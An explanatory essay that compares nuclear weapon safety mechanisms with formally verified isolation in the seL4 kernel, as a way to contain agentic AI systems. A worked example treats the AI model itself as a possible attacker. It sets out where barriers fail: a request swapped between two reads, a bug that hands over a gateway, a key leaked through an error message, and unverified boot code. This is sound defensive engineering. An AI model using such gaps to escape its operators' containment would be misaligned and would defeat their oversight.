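# Formally verified kernels and hardware-enforced isolation as software counterparts to nuclear exclusion regions

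## Exclusion regions in nuclear weapons and barriers in computers

An exclusion region is the enclosed volume inside a nuclear weapon that holds the parts needed for a nuclear detonation and keeps out the electrical energy that could operate them. American designers adopted it after a run of accidents in the 1950s and 1960s, to keep weapons safe in crashes and fires whose details nobody had foreseen. Computers contain barriers with a similar purpose. An operating system keeps one program out of another's memory, a hypervisor separates virtual machines on the same computer, and some processors check every memory access against limits in the hardware. Most such barriers depend on very large amounts of code and on settings that people get wrong. The best candidates for a software exclusion region are the few that rely on a mathematical proof about the code or a check built into the chip. How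 well they work now matters in practice to people who run agentic AI models, which pursue a task over many steps by running code and calling tools.

### Accidents and the Walske criteria

Crews of early American bombers carried the fissile material in a separate capsule and inserted it into the bomb on the way to the target. A crash before the capsule was inserted could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear detonation. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the fissile material inside the weapon, which made the weapon quicker to use but made its safety depend on electrical switches.

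Most of those switches ran on motors powered by the aircraft's 28-volt supply, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998). Engineers assumed that a fire would melt the soldered joints and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon, but they had no technical basis for either belief. In a real fire, charred insulation could quite easily let 28 volts through to the safety switch. Donnell (2011) concludes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that hardware may not protect anyone in an accident unless its designers built it for accidents. According to the slides of Donnell's talk, 25 of the old "ready/safe" switches operated unintentionally between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment faults or human error.

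The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced a nuclear yield. Two of them shaped later weapon design. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out, one with its parachute open. A bomb that falls by accident goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose, so motion alone cannot show whether the drop was intended. In 1964, a B-58 carrying five weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and burned, exposing the weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not planned for.

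After two more crashes, at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968), had scattered radioactive material, the Pentagon asked for numbers. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the Atomic Energy Commission, sent them in a letter of 14 March 1968, which Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes. Before the weapon receives its prearm signal, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

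- 1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime in normal environments, meaning the storage, handling and operation in which the weapon has to stay reliable;
- 1 in 10⁶ per accident or exposure in abnormal environments, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike, where the weapon no longer has to work but still has to be safe.

A nuclear detonation here means a yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order the department approved in August, keeps both figures in force. It also concedes that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

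Zero detonations in 32 accidents is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten per accident, and most of those accidents happened to weapons without the devices described below, the first of which date from about 1973. The case for a rate of one in a million therefore has to rest on the design of the weapons rather than on the accident record.

### The barrier and its strong links

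Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the whole weapon, based its safety design on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means putting a barrier around the detonation-critical parts. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also useless, since some energy has to get in when the president orders a detonation. The barrier therefore needs a gate, called the strong link, which is a rugged switch that stays electrically open, passing no current, unless it receives one specific, deliberate signal.

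A modern weapon has two strong links in series. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, one responds to human intent, through a signal that a person must enter and that the weapon may not store. The other responds to trajectory, through a signal that the weapon generates only after its sensors have registered the expected flight path. Both are mechanical because, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, mechanical parts behave very predictably in an accident. The article describes an electrical strong link with 250 separate pieces, and an engineer can understand each of them.

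### The unique signal

Incompatibility means that the signal that operates a strong link must be unlike anything an accident would produce. Such a signal is hard to design because accidents are not random. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) examines this problem in detail, and its reasoning also applies well to computers.

A unique signal is a sequence of events, usually 24, each of type A or B. Steel teeth inside the strong link encode the correct order. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one position, but a single wrong event locks it, and in most designs no later input can unlock it.

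If an accident produced A and B like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of hitting any given 24-event pattern would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If damaged wiring instead produced A with probability p, a pattern of 23 As and a final B would have probability p²³(1 − p). At p = 1/2 this is the same 6 × 10⁻⁸, but at p = 23/24, a strong bias towards A, it rises to about 0.02.

Spray and Cooper choose a pattern with twelve As and twelve Bs instead of trying to predict which letter an accident will produce more often. An accident that produces A with probability p matches this pattern with probability p¹²(1 − p)¹², which is highest at p = 1/2. Any bias toward either letter lowers the chance of a match, so the pattern makes a fair coin the worst case without having to assume it.

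The pattern must also contain the four pairs AA, AB, BA and BB in nearly equal numbers, because a loose live wire swinging between two contacts would almost certainly generate ABABAB and so on, which has equal numbers of As and Bs. Further rules guard against long runs, repeats and symmetry. Spray and Cooper's formula gives a worst-case probability of about one in eight million for the example they print. The target for a whole safety subsystem is a failure probability of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, so an unnoticed regularity could make the pattern a thousand times weaker than calculated and still leave it near the strict end of that range. Spray and Cooper say that the choice of 24 events is partly engineering judgment.

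Two further rules matter for the comparison with software. The first is that equipment between the operator and the strong link, which can include computers, may pass only one event at a time and may not store the pattern. A burning computer in that channel then has no pattern to replay, and designers can leave the whole channel out of their safety analysis. The second covers strong links that can reset after a wrong event. Spray and Cooper write that the safety theme for these can only be delay, because an electrical fault might cause repeated attempts for weeks. They assume 30 days of attempts at full speed, and one device of this type, the MC2969, needed 47 events instead of 24.

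The unique signal pattern is usually unclassified. It is chosen so that fires, lightning or swinging wires are unlikely to produce it. It does not stop a person who knows the sequence and can reach the input. A separate set of measures, called use control, guards against that. Software barriers mostly face deliberate attackers, who look for a weak spot and try again after each failure.

### A fire, step by step

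No barrier survives everything, so the principle of inoperability requires an essential part inside the barrier to fail permanently before the barrier does. This part, called the weak link, is commonly the capacitor that stores the energy for firing the detonators, made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature.

Wolfgang describes a road accident involving a warhead, in which a power line comes down and the vehicle's fuel catches fire. The crash destroys the ordinary on/off safety switch, as the designers expect, because they rely on that switch only in normal conditions. Current from the power line reaches the strong links, but neither receives its pattern, so neither passes energy on. The weak link is still intact at this stage, so all the protection comes from the two strong links.

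The fire then heats the assembly. In the example on Donnell's slides, the capacitor fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F. Between those temperatures, the strong link still holds and the weapon can't fire without the capacitor. Above 1,100°F the strong link's behavior is unpredictable, but this doesn't matter because the capacitor has already failed.

Wolfgang calls this a thermal race, in which the weak link must always fail before the strong link does. That happens reliably only if both parts heat up together. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of strong links, the weak-link capacitor sometimes sat some distance away, so a local hot spot could compromise the strong link first. Another gap was the detonator cables, which have to run from the firing unit to the explosive. Stray energy entering through the cables would bypass the strong links, and designers later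 added a strong link at the detonator.

### Independence and assured safety

Two strong links that each fail with probability 10⁻³ both fail with probability 10⁻⁶, and the third switch lowers the figure to 10⁻⁹ in normal conditions, which is how the design reaches Walske's numbers. The design also makes those numbers checkable, because testers can check the 10⁻³ rate of each link instead of the combined rate. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻³ takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure, while 10⁻⁶ would take about three million, far more parts than anyone would build.

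Multiplying the two switches' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. If one blow, one hot spot or one manufacturing flaw can disable both, the second factor is close to 1 and the pair is hardly better than a single switch. For this reason, the two strong links use different mechanisms and different patterns, and the Department of Defense lists independence as a fourth principle alongside the other three. Plummer and Greenwood admit that designers sometimes lacked the space to give each strong link its own weak link and its own way of passing energy.

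Sandia calls its overall aim assured safety, which Donnell defines as a design that is safe in any accident, including those the designers never considered. For a weapon, this means isolation must last until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. The argument relies on properties such as melting temperature, which hold in any fire, so it does not need a complete list of fires. Donnell says bluntly that testing cannot replace this argument, since no number of destroyed weapons would cover all the possible accidents. He also grants that independent reviewers always find some aspect of a design that falls short of what "assured" implies.

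### How computers keep programs apart

Sandia's engineers now face the same requirement in digital parts, where they cannot rely on a component melting at a known temperature. In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues describe safety requirements for weapon electronics as things that must always or never happen. They argue that testing can show that a circuit does its job but not that it will never do something else, because a device with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states. With 300 bits, there are already more states than atoms in the observable universe. They propose formal methods instead, which use mathematical proof to cover every state of a model at once. In *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues applied this approach to state machines and C code for controllers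 of this kind.

Controllers are small. General-purpose computers are not, and their barriers need some vocabulary.

A processor runs code in at least two modes. Privileged code can change which memory a program may use, control devices and stop other programs. If unprivileged code attempts any of these, the processor blocks it and hands control to privileged code. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode. Everything else, from a web browser to a script written by an AI model, normally runs without privilege and has to make system calls, which are requests to the kernel for services such as opening a file or sending data.

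Memory protection is the basic barrier between programs. Each program has its own set of memory addresses, and a circuit in the processor translates each address into a physical location by looking it up in tables. The tables cover memory in small blocks, often of 4 kilobytes, and record whether the program may read, write to or execute code from each block. If no entry in the tables leads to a location, the program cannot address it. Only privileged code can edit the tables, so the barrier depends on the correctness of the kernel that maintains them.

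A hypervisor adds a layer beneath the kernel. It runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own kernel, and keeps a second set of tables that determines which physical memory each virtual machine gets. An attacker who takes over one kernel must still defeat the hypervisor.

Network cards, disks and graphics processors read and write memory on their own, by direct memory access (DMA), because passing every byte through the processor would be too slow. DMA bypasses the processor's translation tables, so without further protection, a program that controls a device can make it overwrite the kernel. The IOMMU (Arm calls it an SMMU) is the counterpart of the detonator strong link. It gives each device its own table of permitted memory, but it protects memory only if privileged code has switched it on and filled in the tables correctly.

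The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means able to break the guarantee and implies nothing about quality. For ordinary programs on a Linux machine, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the firmware and a kernel with tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine uses only a fraction of them. Donnell's rule for weapons is to minimize the number of safety-critical features, and the strong link, with 250 pieces, shows how far designers can take this. The unique signal follows the same rule because it lets designers leave a whole communication channel out of the analysis.

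### The parts of an agentic system

People often speak of "containing the model" as though the model were a single program. It is several things, usually on several machines.

The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. They are stored in the memory of accelerators, typically graphics processors, and a serving program feeds them input and collects the text they generate. The weights cannot open a file or send a packet. A second program, often called a scaffold or harness, sends the model the task and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and sends back the result. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The tools may include a command line, a web browser, a database or an email account, and many of them need a network connection and stored passwords or keys.

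Where the barrier should go depends on the threat. To stop code that the model writes from damaging the host computer, designers put the command line behind a barrier. Protecting the weights from theft means enclosing the accelerators and the serving program, which brings in large device drivers and heavy DMA traffic. Neither barrier does much about an email that the agent has permission to send, because the email goes out through a permitted channel, a route across the barrier that the designers allow on purpose. A later section considers whether anything like a unique signal could guard such a channel.

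### Configuration, proof and silicon

Most barriers around agents today rest on configuration. A firewall rule lists the network addresses that traffic may reach. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel restricts to a limited view of the machine, and a container profile lists the system calls those processes may make. Such a barrier can fail because somebody wrote the wrong rule, for instance by allowing an address that forwards traffic to any other, or because the code that enforces the rule has a bug. For containers, that code is the large kernel shared by every program on the machine.

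A proof removes the second kind of failure, within limits. If a kernel's code provably does what its specification says (the seL4 microkernel is the best-known case), no sequence of system calls will make it do anything else. But a proved kernel will still enforce a bad rule, such as a configuration that gives the agent access to the wrong memory. Mayo (2017) adds in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* that a proof covers only the written requirements and holds only within the model of the system, so a physical attack that the model leaves out can still succeed.

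Hardware isolation puts the check in circuits, where no program running on the chip can edit it. Memory protection has worked this way for decades. Newer designs check individual pointers, or encrypt memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. But circuits have bugs, and a manufacturer cannot always repair a chip after selling it. Software also has to tell the circuits what to enforce, so the barrier still depends on configuration. In practice a barrier combines circuits, software and configuration, and it is useful to ask which one it relies on most.

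### Four questions for a barrier

The nuclear design suggests four questions to ask about any barrier in a computer, and they come up again for each system in the following sections.

Walske's criteria set a maximum probability for one event, a nuclear yield. They do not cover whether the weapon survives the fire or whether plutonium escapes. Similarly, a computer barrier may stop a program from changing data but not from reading it, or the reverse. A proof about code shows that something cannot happen if the proof's assumptions are true. It does not give a figure like 10⁻⁶, and the probability that the assumptions are true is usually unknown.

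Strong links in nuclear weapons guard against accidents. A software barrier may have to stop a hostile program, a hostile program that also controls a device, the machine's owner, or someone with a probe and an hour of physical access to the hardware. A barrier that works well against one of these attackers can be worthless against another.

The weapon's exclusion region depends on assumptions about melting points, the placement of the capacitor and the independence of the two strong links. For a computer, the assumptions include the processor's behaviour, the compiler, the IOMMU settings and whatever the proof takes as given. Independence is especially doubtful for two software barriers on one processor, because a single flaw in the processor may defeat both.

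In a hot enough fire, the strong link fails, but by then the weak link has already disabled the weapon. An ordinary computer has no comparable weak link. When an attacker exploits a kernel flaw, the machine keeps running at full speed under the attacker's control, and the operator may see nothing unusual.

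## How the seL4 kernel is proved to isolate programs

Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that mainstream operating systems are so large that they contain thousands of faults, using a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, few enough that its designers in Sydney could prove that the code meets its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) published the proof in *seL4* and wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first for a complete general-purpose kernel.

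seL4 is a microkernel, so it keeps only the functions that must run with full privilege. It manages threads, address spaces, messages between programs, interrupts and limits on processor time. File systems, network software and all device drivers except a timer run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. Small size helps, but Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems that also use microkernels.

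### Kernel capabilities

A program on seL4 can affect an object outside itself, such as a page of memory, a thread or a message channel, only if it holds a kernel capability for that object. The kernel stores capabilities in tables in its own memory. A program refers to a capability by its slot number in the table, so it can use the capability but cannot edit or forge it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that seL4 has six system calls. Five require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor.

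Each capability carries specific rights, so one capability to a message channel may allow only sending and another only receiving. A send capability can also carry a badge, a number that the kernel delivers with every message and that the sender cannot change. A program with several clients can use these badges to tell them apart.

A program that holds a capability can derive another from it, with the same or fewer rights, and pass the new one to a different program. The kernel records each derivation in a tree. Revoking a capability deletes everything below it in the tree, so a supervisor can withdraw in one operation all the access it gave to an agent, including copies the agent passed on. Revocation is the nearest thing in seL4 to a weak link, but someone has to notice the problem and trigger it, whereas a capacitor used as a weak link fails in a fire without anyone's help.

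### Memory without a heap

Most kernels have a heap, a pool of memory they use for their own records when programs open files or start threads. A hostile program can exhaust the heap by making enough requests. seL4 has no heap. When the machine starts, the kernel reserves a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first user program capabilities to the rest, which is called untyped memory.

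A program that wants a new thread has to supply the memory for it. It invokes an operation called retype on untyped memory that it holds, and the kernel turns that memory into a thread record and returns a capability to it. The program can then control the thread through the kernel but cannot write to the record directly. An agent that creates ten thousand threads uses up only its own allotment of memory. This arrangement also shortened the proof, because a user program decides how much memory each program gets, and Klein and colleagues only had to prove that the kernel's part is safe.

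Reusing memory could break isolation. If a program could turn a page table, which the processor uses to translate addresses, back into ordinary memory while the processor was still using it, the program could edit the table to give itself access to the entire machine. The kernel must therefore establish that nothing still refers to the old object before its memory is reused, and searching all of memory for references would be slow.

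The kernel can use the derivation tree to confirm, with a single pointer comparison, that a piece of untyped memory contains no object in use. Every object in use has at least one capability, and every capability to an object made from a piece of untyped memory sits below that piece in the tree, so an untyped capability with no children has no objects in use in its memory. Facts like these, which hold before and after every kernel call, are called invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them, and deleting and retyping objects caused the most trouble.

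### From specification to machine code

The proof links four descriptions of the same kernel. Most of the proof is written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof people write.

The abstract specification gives the result of each kernel call but leaves out the method. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick some runnable thread or the idle thread. The executable design supplies the method, which for scheduling is to search the queues from the highest priority down and let threads of equal priority take turns. The C code adds details such as linked lists and packed bits, and the binary is what the processor runs. The designers wrote the executable design in Haskell, a functional programming language, and tried it on a simulated machine. They then rewrote it by hand in C, partly for speed and partly because the software Haskell needs to run is much bigger than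 the kernel.

A detailed description *refines* an abstract one if everything the detailed version can do is something the abstract version allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that links each concrete state s to an abstract state σ that represents it. They then showed that the link survives every step:

- if R(σ, s) holds and the C code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

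The scheduler is a simplified example. The specification has a set of runnable threads, say {1, 3}, and the C code has a linked list, 3 → 1. R holds if the list contains exactly the members of the set. When the C code takes thread 3 from the front of the list, the specification can also pick thread 3, because it may pick any member, and the list and the set still match afterwards. Repeating this argument for each step shows that every run of the C code, however long, has a matching run of the specification.

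This is why a property proved of the specification also holds for the C code. Suppose someone proves that no run of the specification lets a program write to memory outside its authority. If a run of the C code allowed such a write, the specification would have a matching run, and by R that run would include the same write. The specification has no such run, so neither does the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable design refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable design, which together imply that the C code refines the abstract specification.

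The proof models user programs as arbitrary changes to any memory they can reach, so the result covers every program, whether "benign, buggy, or malicious". Nobody has to predict what code an AI model will write. Donnell's assured safety has a similar advantage because it does not depend on a complete list of accidents.

A compiler mistake can turn a correct C program into a faulty binary, and the compiler for seL4 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The team therefore checks the compiler's output instead of trusting the compiler. Separate tools use a formal model of the processor's instructions to prove that the finished binary behaves as the C code should. Automatic solvers do much of this work outside Isabelle, so Klein and colleagues conceded in 2014 that the result was not, strictly speaking, one end-to-end theorem in Isabelle. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy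 Systems, the research group behind the kernel, lists this step as complete for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

If the assumptions about hardware, start-up code and a few hand-written instructions are true, the kernel never crashes or loops forever, and no malformed system call can subvert it. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the code still has exactly the same bugs as its specification. The team removed a few access rights from the specification that made little sense, such as a "read-only" capability to a thread. The next step was to prove that the specification itself keeps programs apart.

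### Integrity

In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved that a program can change only what it has authority to change. A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so the paper groups everything in the system under a few labels, usually one per component. A policy P is a list of triples (x, r, y), each of which gives component x the right r over y. The rights include reading, writing, sending and receiving. The Grant right lets a program send capabilities along with a message, and the Everything right gives complete control.

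Write auth(s) for all the authority that exists in state s, including access through page tables. If component x makes a kernel call that takes the system from s to s′, and auth(s) ⊆ P at the start, then:

- **Authority confinement:** auth(s′) ⊆ P, so the call cannot create authority beyond the policy.
- **Integrity:** everything that differs between s and s′ is something that P allows x to change.

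Both statements concern a single call, but they chain together, so they hold after any number of calls. Between calls, a program can write to its own memory without involving the kernel. The page tables limit those writes, and because the page tables are part of auth(s), the policy covers the writes as well.

The policy must meet some conditions. A component covered by the theorem may not have Everything over another, because it could then act through the other component at will. Two components that can pass capabilities to each other must share a label, so the theorem treats them as one and guarantees no protection between them. Sewell and colleagues spent about ten person-months on this proof and found nothing in the kernel that broke integrity.

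### Noninterference

Confidentiality is harder to define, because a leak shows up only as a difference between two runs of a program. An observer who sees exactly the same thing whether a secret bit is 0 or 1 has learned nothing about the bit.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a property of this kind, noninterference, for 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. The system designer assigns programs to domains, which take turns on the processor in a fixed order, and decides which domain may pass information to which. Write s ≈ᵤ t if domain u sees no difference between the states s and t, and let v be the domain whose turn it is in both. The theorem, in simplified form, covers one step from s to s′ and one from t to t′:

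- if s ≈ᵤ t, and if s ≈ᵥ t wherever the policy allows v to inform u, then s′ ≈ᵤ t′.

The state visible to u after a step can thus depend on the state visible to u before it and, if the policy permits, on the state that was visible to v. A secret in any other domain does not affect it. According to the seL4 project's page on its proofs, this protection applies between domains, not between arbitrary threads. The theorem does not cover leaks through timing.

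Refinement alone does not prove confidentiality, because the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread. A C scheduler that picked thread 1 when a secret bit was 0 and thread 3 when it was 1 would still refine that specification, but it would reveal the bit to any program that could detect which thread ran. A proof of confidentiality therefore needs a specification that determines every choice a program could observe.

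### An agent, a gateway and a network driver

Suppose an operator runs an AI agent's tools in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. The agent may reach the internet only through a gateway, a small program that checks each request against a list of approved addresses and adds a secret access key. A separate driver operates the network card. The three components communicate through four shared pages of memory, each with a signal that prompts the receiver to read it.

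| Component | Shared pages it can write, with the right to signal | Shared pages it can only read, with the right to receive the signal | Other capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's virtual machine | Request | Reply | Its own memory and threads |
| Gateway | Reply, Outgoing | Request, Incoming | Its own memory and threads, including the secret key |
| Network driver | Incoming | Outgoing | Its own memory and threads, the network card's controls and its interrupt |

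The policy P contains triples such as (agent, Write, Request) and (gateway, Read, Request). No triple gives the agent any right over the Outgoing page, the card's controls or the driver's memory, and none of the three components holds Grant over a shared channel. P does have to permit every component to signal the driver's interrupt channel, because the card may interrupt the processor while any component is running, and the theorem attributes the signal to that component.

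Even if an attacker, or the model itself, controls everything in the agent's virtual machine, including the Linux kernel, the integrity theorem implies that no sequence of system calls from that machine can alter the gateway's list of approved addresses or the driver's code. Authority confinement also prevents the agent from acquiring a capability to the network card, so it can reach the network only through the gateway. The agent can retype all its memory into new threads, but those threads have no more authority than it already had.

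The agent can still write anything to the Request page at any time. If the gateway checked an address on that page and then read the page again to send the request, the agent could swap the address between the two reads. The theorem does not rule this out, because the agent has the right to write there, so the gateway has to copy each request into its own memory before checking it. A bug in the code that interprets requests would be worse, because an attacker who used it to take over the gateway would have the secret key and could send anything to the driver without violating the policy. The gateway might also forward a harmful request that satisfies its rules.

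To see what noninterference adds, suppose each component has its own domain and two runs differ only in one bit of the secret key. When the agent runs, what it sees next depends only on what it has already seen, so nothing it does can extract the key from the gateway's memory. When the gateway runs, the two runs may diverge, because the policy allows the gateway to send information to the agent. A gateway that carelessly copied the key into an error message on the Reply page would not violate any theorem. Keeping the key secret therefore depends on what the gateway writes to its two outgoing channels. If it encrypts its traffic before passing it on, even a compromised driver receives only scrambled data.

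The gateway can be short enough for people to check this. Heiser reports that most components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code, and that early attempts suggest it is feasible to verify such components with automatic tools.

An operator would probably also want to destroy the virtual machine after each task and start a clean one. In Sewell and colleagues' example, a manager program connects a terminal to one of two networks through a router that runs Linux. Whenever the user switches networks, the manager deletes the router and creates a new one. Such a manager needs control over the components it creates, so it does not meet the policy conditions, and the integrity theorem does not cover its actions. Someone has to verify the manager's code separately. The program that first hands out the capabilities also needs separate verification, although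 the seL4 project supplies a verified one for some configurations.

### The cost of the proof

Heiser says the first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C. The 2009 paper gives 8,700 lines of C and reports about nine more person-years spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about five times as much work as the kernel.

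Every later change to the kernel requires work on the proof. Klein and colleagues took a day to add a system call that combined several existing ones, and adjusting the proof took less than a week of one person's time. Adding a new kind of single-use capability for replying to messages changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

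According to Heiser, the proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If that holds, a kernel with a specification ten times as large would take a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years. He concludes that such a labor-intensive proof makes sense only for software that many systems can reuse. Proving all of Linux this way is infeasible, which is why the example above puts Linux inside the barrier.

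### The defect record

Before the team started verifying the C code in earnest, students using the kernel and engineers adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects. The team found another 144 during the proof. The total was about 18 defects per thousand lines, in code written from a very precise design. Many were typos or misreadings of the design, but they were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the interrupt hardware returned 0xFF to indicate that no interrupt was waiting, but one place in the code checked for zero instead.

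The seL4 project claims that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since that proof was completed in 2009, or an integrity defect since integrity was proved. At Heiser's rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, 10,000 lines of ordinary code would contain 10 to 30. The project acknowledges defects in configurations that the proof does not cover, such as those that use several processor cores or Intel's virtualization hardware. Even in verified configurations, it has found small defects in every unverified category, including the start-up code and the assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

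The claim comes from the kernel's developers, though anyone can inspect the code and rerun the proofs. It also depends on what counts as a defect in verified code. If the start-up code sets up the hardware wrongly, that counts as a defect in unverified code, and if the specification contains a surprise, the code that implements it still counts as correct. The absence of known defects in the verified code is good evidence that the proofs are sound, but weaker evidence about a complete machine running seL4, which also relies on all the parts where the project did find defects.

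Outsiders have run a comparable test on a different proved program. The project cites a study in which researchers searched C compilers for errors that make them produce wrong code. They found such errors in every compiler they tested except a development version of CompCert, which has its own correctness proof, despite using about six years of processor time searching it.

### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

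The best-known tests of seL4 against human attackers come from HACMS, a program that the US defense research agency DARPA ran until 2017. It covered two aircraft and two ground vehicles, according to CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017). Most of the published detail is about the aircraft, which were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

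A Red Team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases, according to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. When the vehicles ran their original software, the testers compromised the quadcopter trivially and the helicopter within an hour.

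The researchers then rebuilt much of the software, using seL4 on the computer that handles communication and the camera. DARPA's case study *HACMS* describes the tests on the helicopter. The Red Team had six weeks to break into the new system and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the part of the system that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it or disrupt anything else. They failed again when the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board.

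Starting the attackers inside the camera software was the most informative part of the exercise. It tested the internal barrier directly, without first requiring a successful radio attack, and it closely resembles the situation of an agent that already runs code in its own virtual machine. The comparison with the original software is also useful because it shows that the testers could break into an ordinary version of the same aircraft.

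DARPA overstates the result, however, when it describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck. Cofer and colleagues state that most of the tool that assembled the final software was not formally verified, and the helicopter's flight-control computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The researchers also rewrote critical code in a safer programming language and added new authentication, so keeping the Red Team out cannot be credited to seL4 alone. They assumed from the outset that an attacker could always jam the radio, and they had no straightforward defense against one who had taken over an authorized user's identity. The Red Team itself concluded more cautiously that the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack".

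In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to take it over. Nobody did, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The organizers had disabled flight for safety. Cofer explained in a presentation there that attackers could do anything to the camera software, and even crash its virtual machine, without affecting control of the drone. Ground controllers could then restart the virtual machine remotely. In the accompanying video, a Red Team broke into a conventional version of the drone through a flaw in the camera software, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it away.

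An open challenge at a convention is weaker evidence than the Red Team's six weeks. The magazine does not report how many people tried or for how long, and a hacker who had found a way through a kernel used in military systems might have had reasons not to disclose it. The challenge also mainly tested integrity, because the goal was to seize the drone, and an attacker who only read a secret from another component would not have won.

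## What the seL4 proof assumes and which systems it covers

Every theorem about seL4 rules out some program behavior only if certain assumptions are true. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. The Foundation, which maintains the kernel, argues that anyone deciding whether to trust seL4 can then examine a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. In July 2026 it reported that two of the assumptions had been false on verified versions of the kernel.

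### Assembly code

C cannot express some kernel operations, such as switching the processor in and out of privileged mode, so about 340 lines of the Arm version are handwritten in assembly, the processor's own instructions. Other versions contain a similar amount. Most of this code runs when a program enters or leaves the kernel. A mistake there could leave one program's values in the processor's registers for the next program to read, or let one program overwrite another's values.

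Something similar happened with PAR_EL1, the register in which Arm processors report the result of an address lookup. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the kernel did not switch this register properly between virtual machines. With precise timing, one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The Foundation rated the severity as medium. The defect affected verified configurations because the proofs assume the kernel switches registers correctly. On 64-bit Arm, it dated back to version 9.0.0.

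The Foundation's developers review the assembly code by hand and test it heavily. Other research groups have proved similar assembly code correct, so the lack of a proof for seL4's assembly code is due more to unfinished work than to a limit of the method.

### Boot code

Like mathematical induction, the refinement proof needs a starting case. It shows that each step of the kernel preserves the match between code and specification, but it assumes that they match in the first state. About 1,200 lines of boot code have to produce that state, and no current proof covers them. If this code gave the first user program a capability to untyped memory that overlapped the kernel's own memory, the program could turn the overlap into ordinary pages and rewrite the kernel. The proof would not rule this out, because it applies only when the kernel starts in a state that matches the specification.

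The seL4 team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, down to an executable specification. The boot code is now reviewed manually, and version 16.0.0 adds run-time checks on the memory regions that the kernel receives at boot. The boot code is hard to verify partly because it makes many decisions that depend on the type of machine. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, which is building a hypervisor on seL4, proposes moving those decisions into a separate program that runs first and passes the kernel a map of the machine's resources. That program would still need checking, but the kernel's requirements for its starting state would be much easier to write down.

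### Caches and address translation

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches and copies of recently used address translations in a small store called the TLB, and both can become outdated. If the kernel removes a page from a program's tables but the old translation remains in the TLB, the program can keep using the page after the kernel has given it to another program. The proofs leave caches and the TLB out of the model and assume that the kernel clears them correctly at the right times.

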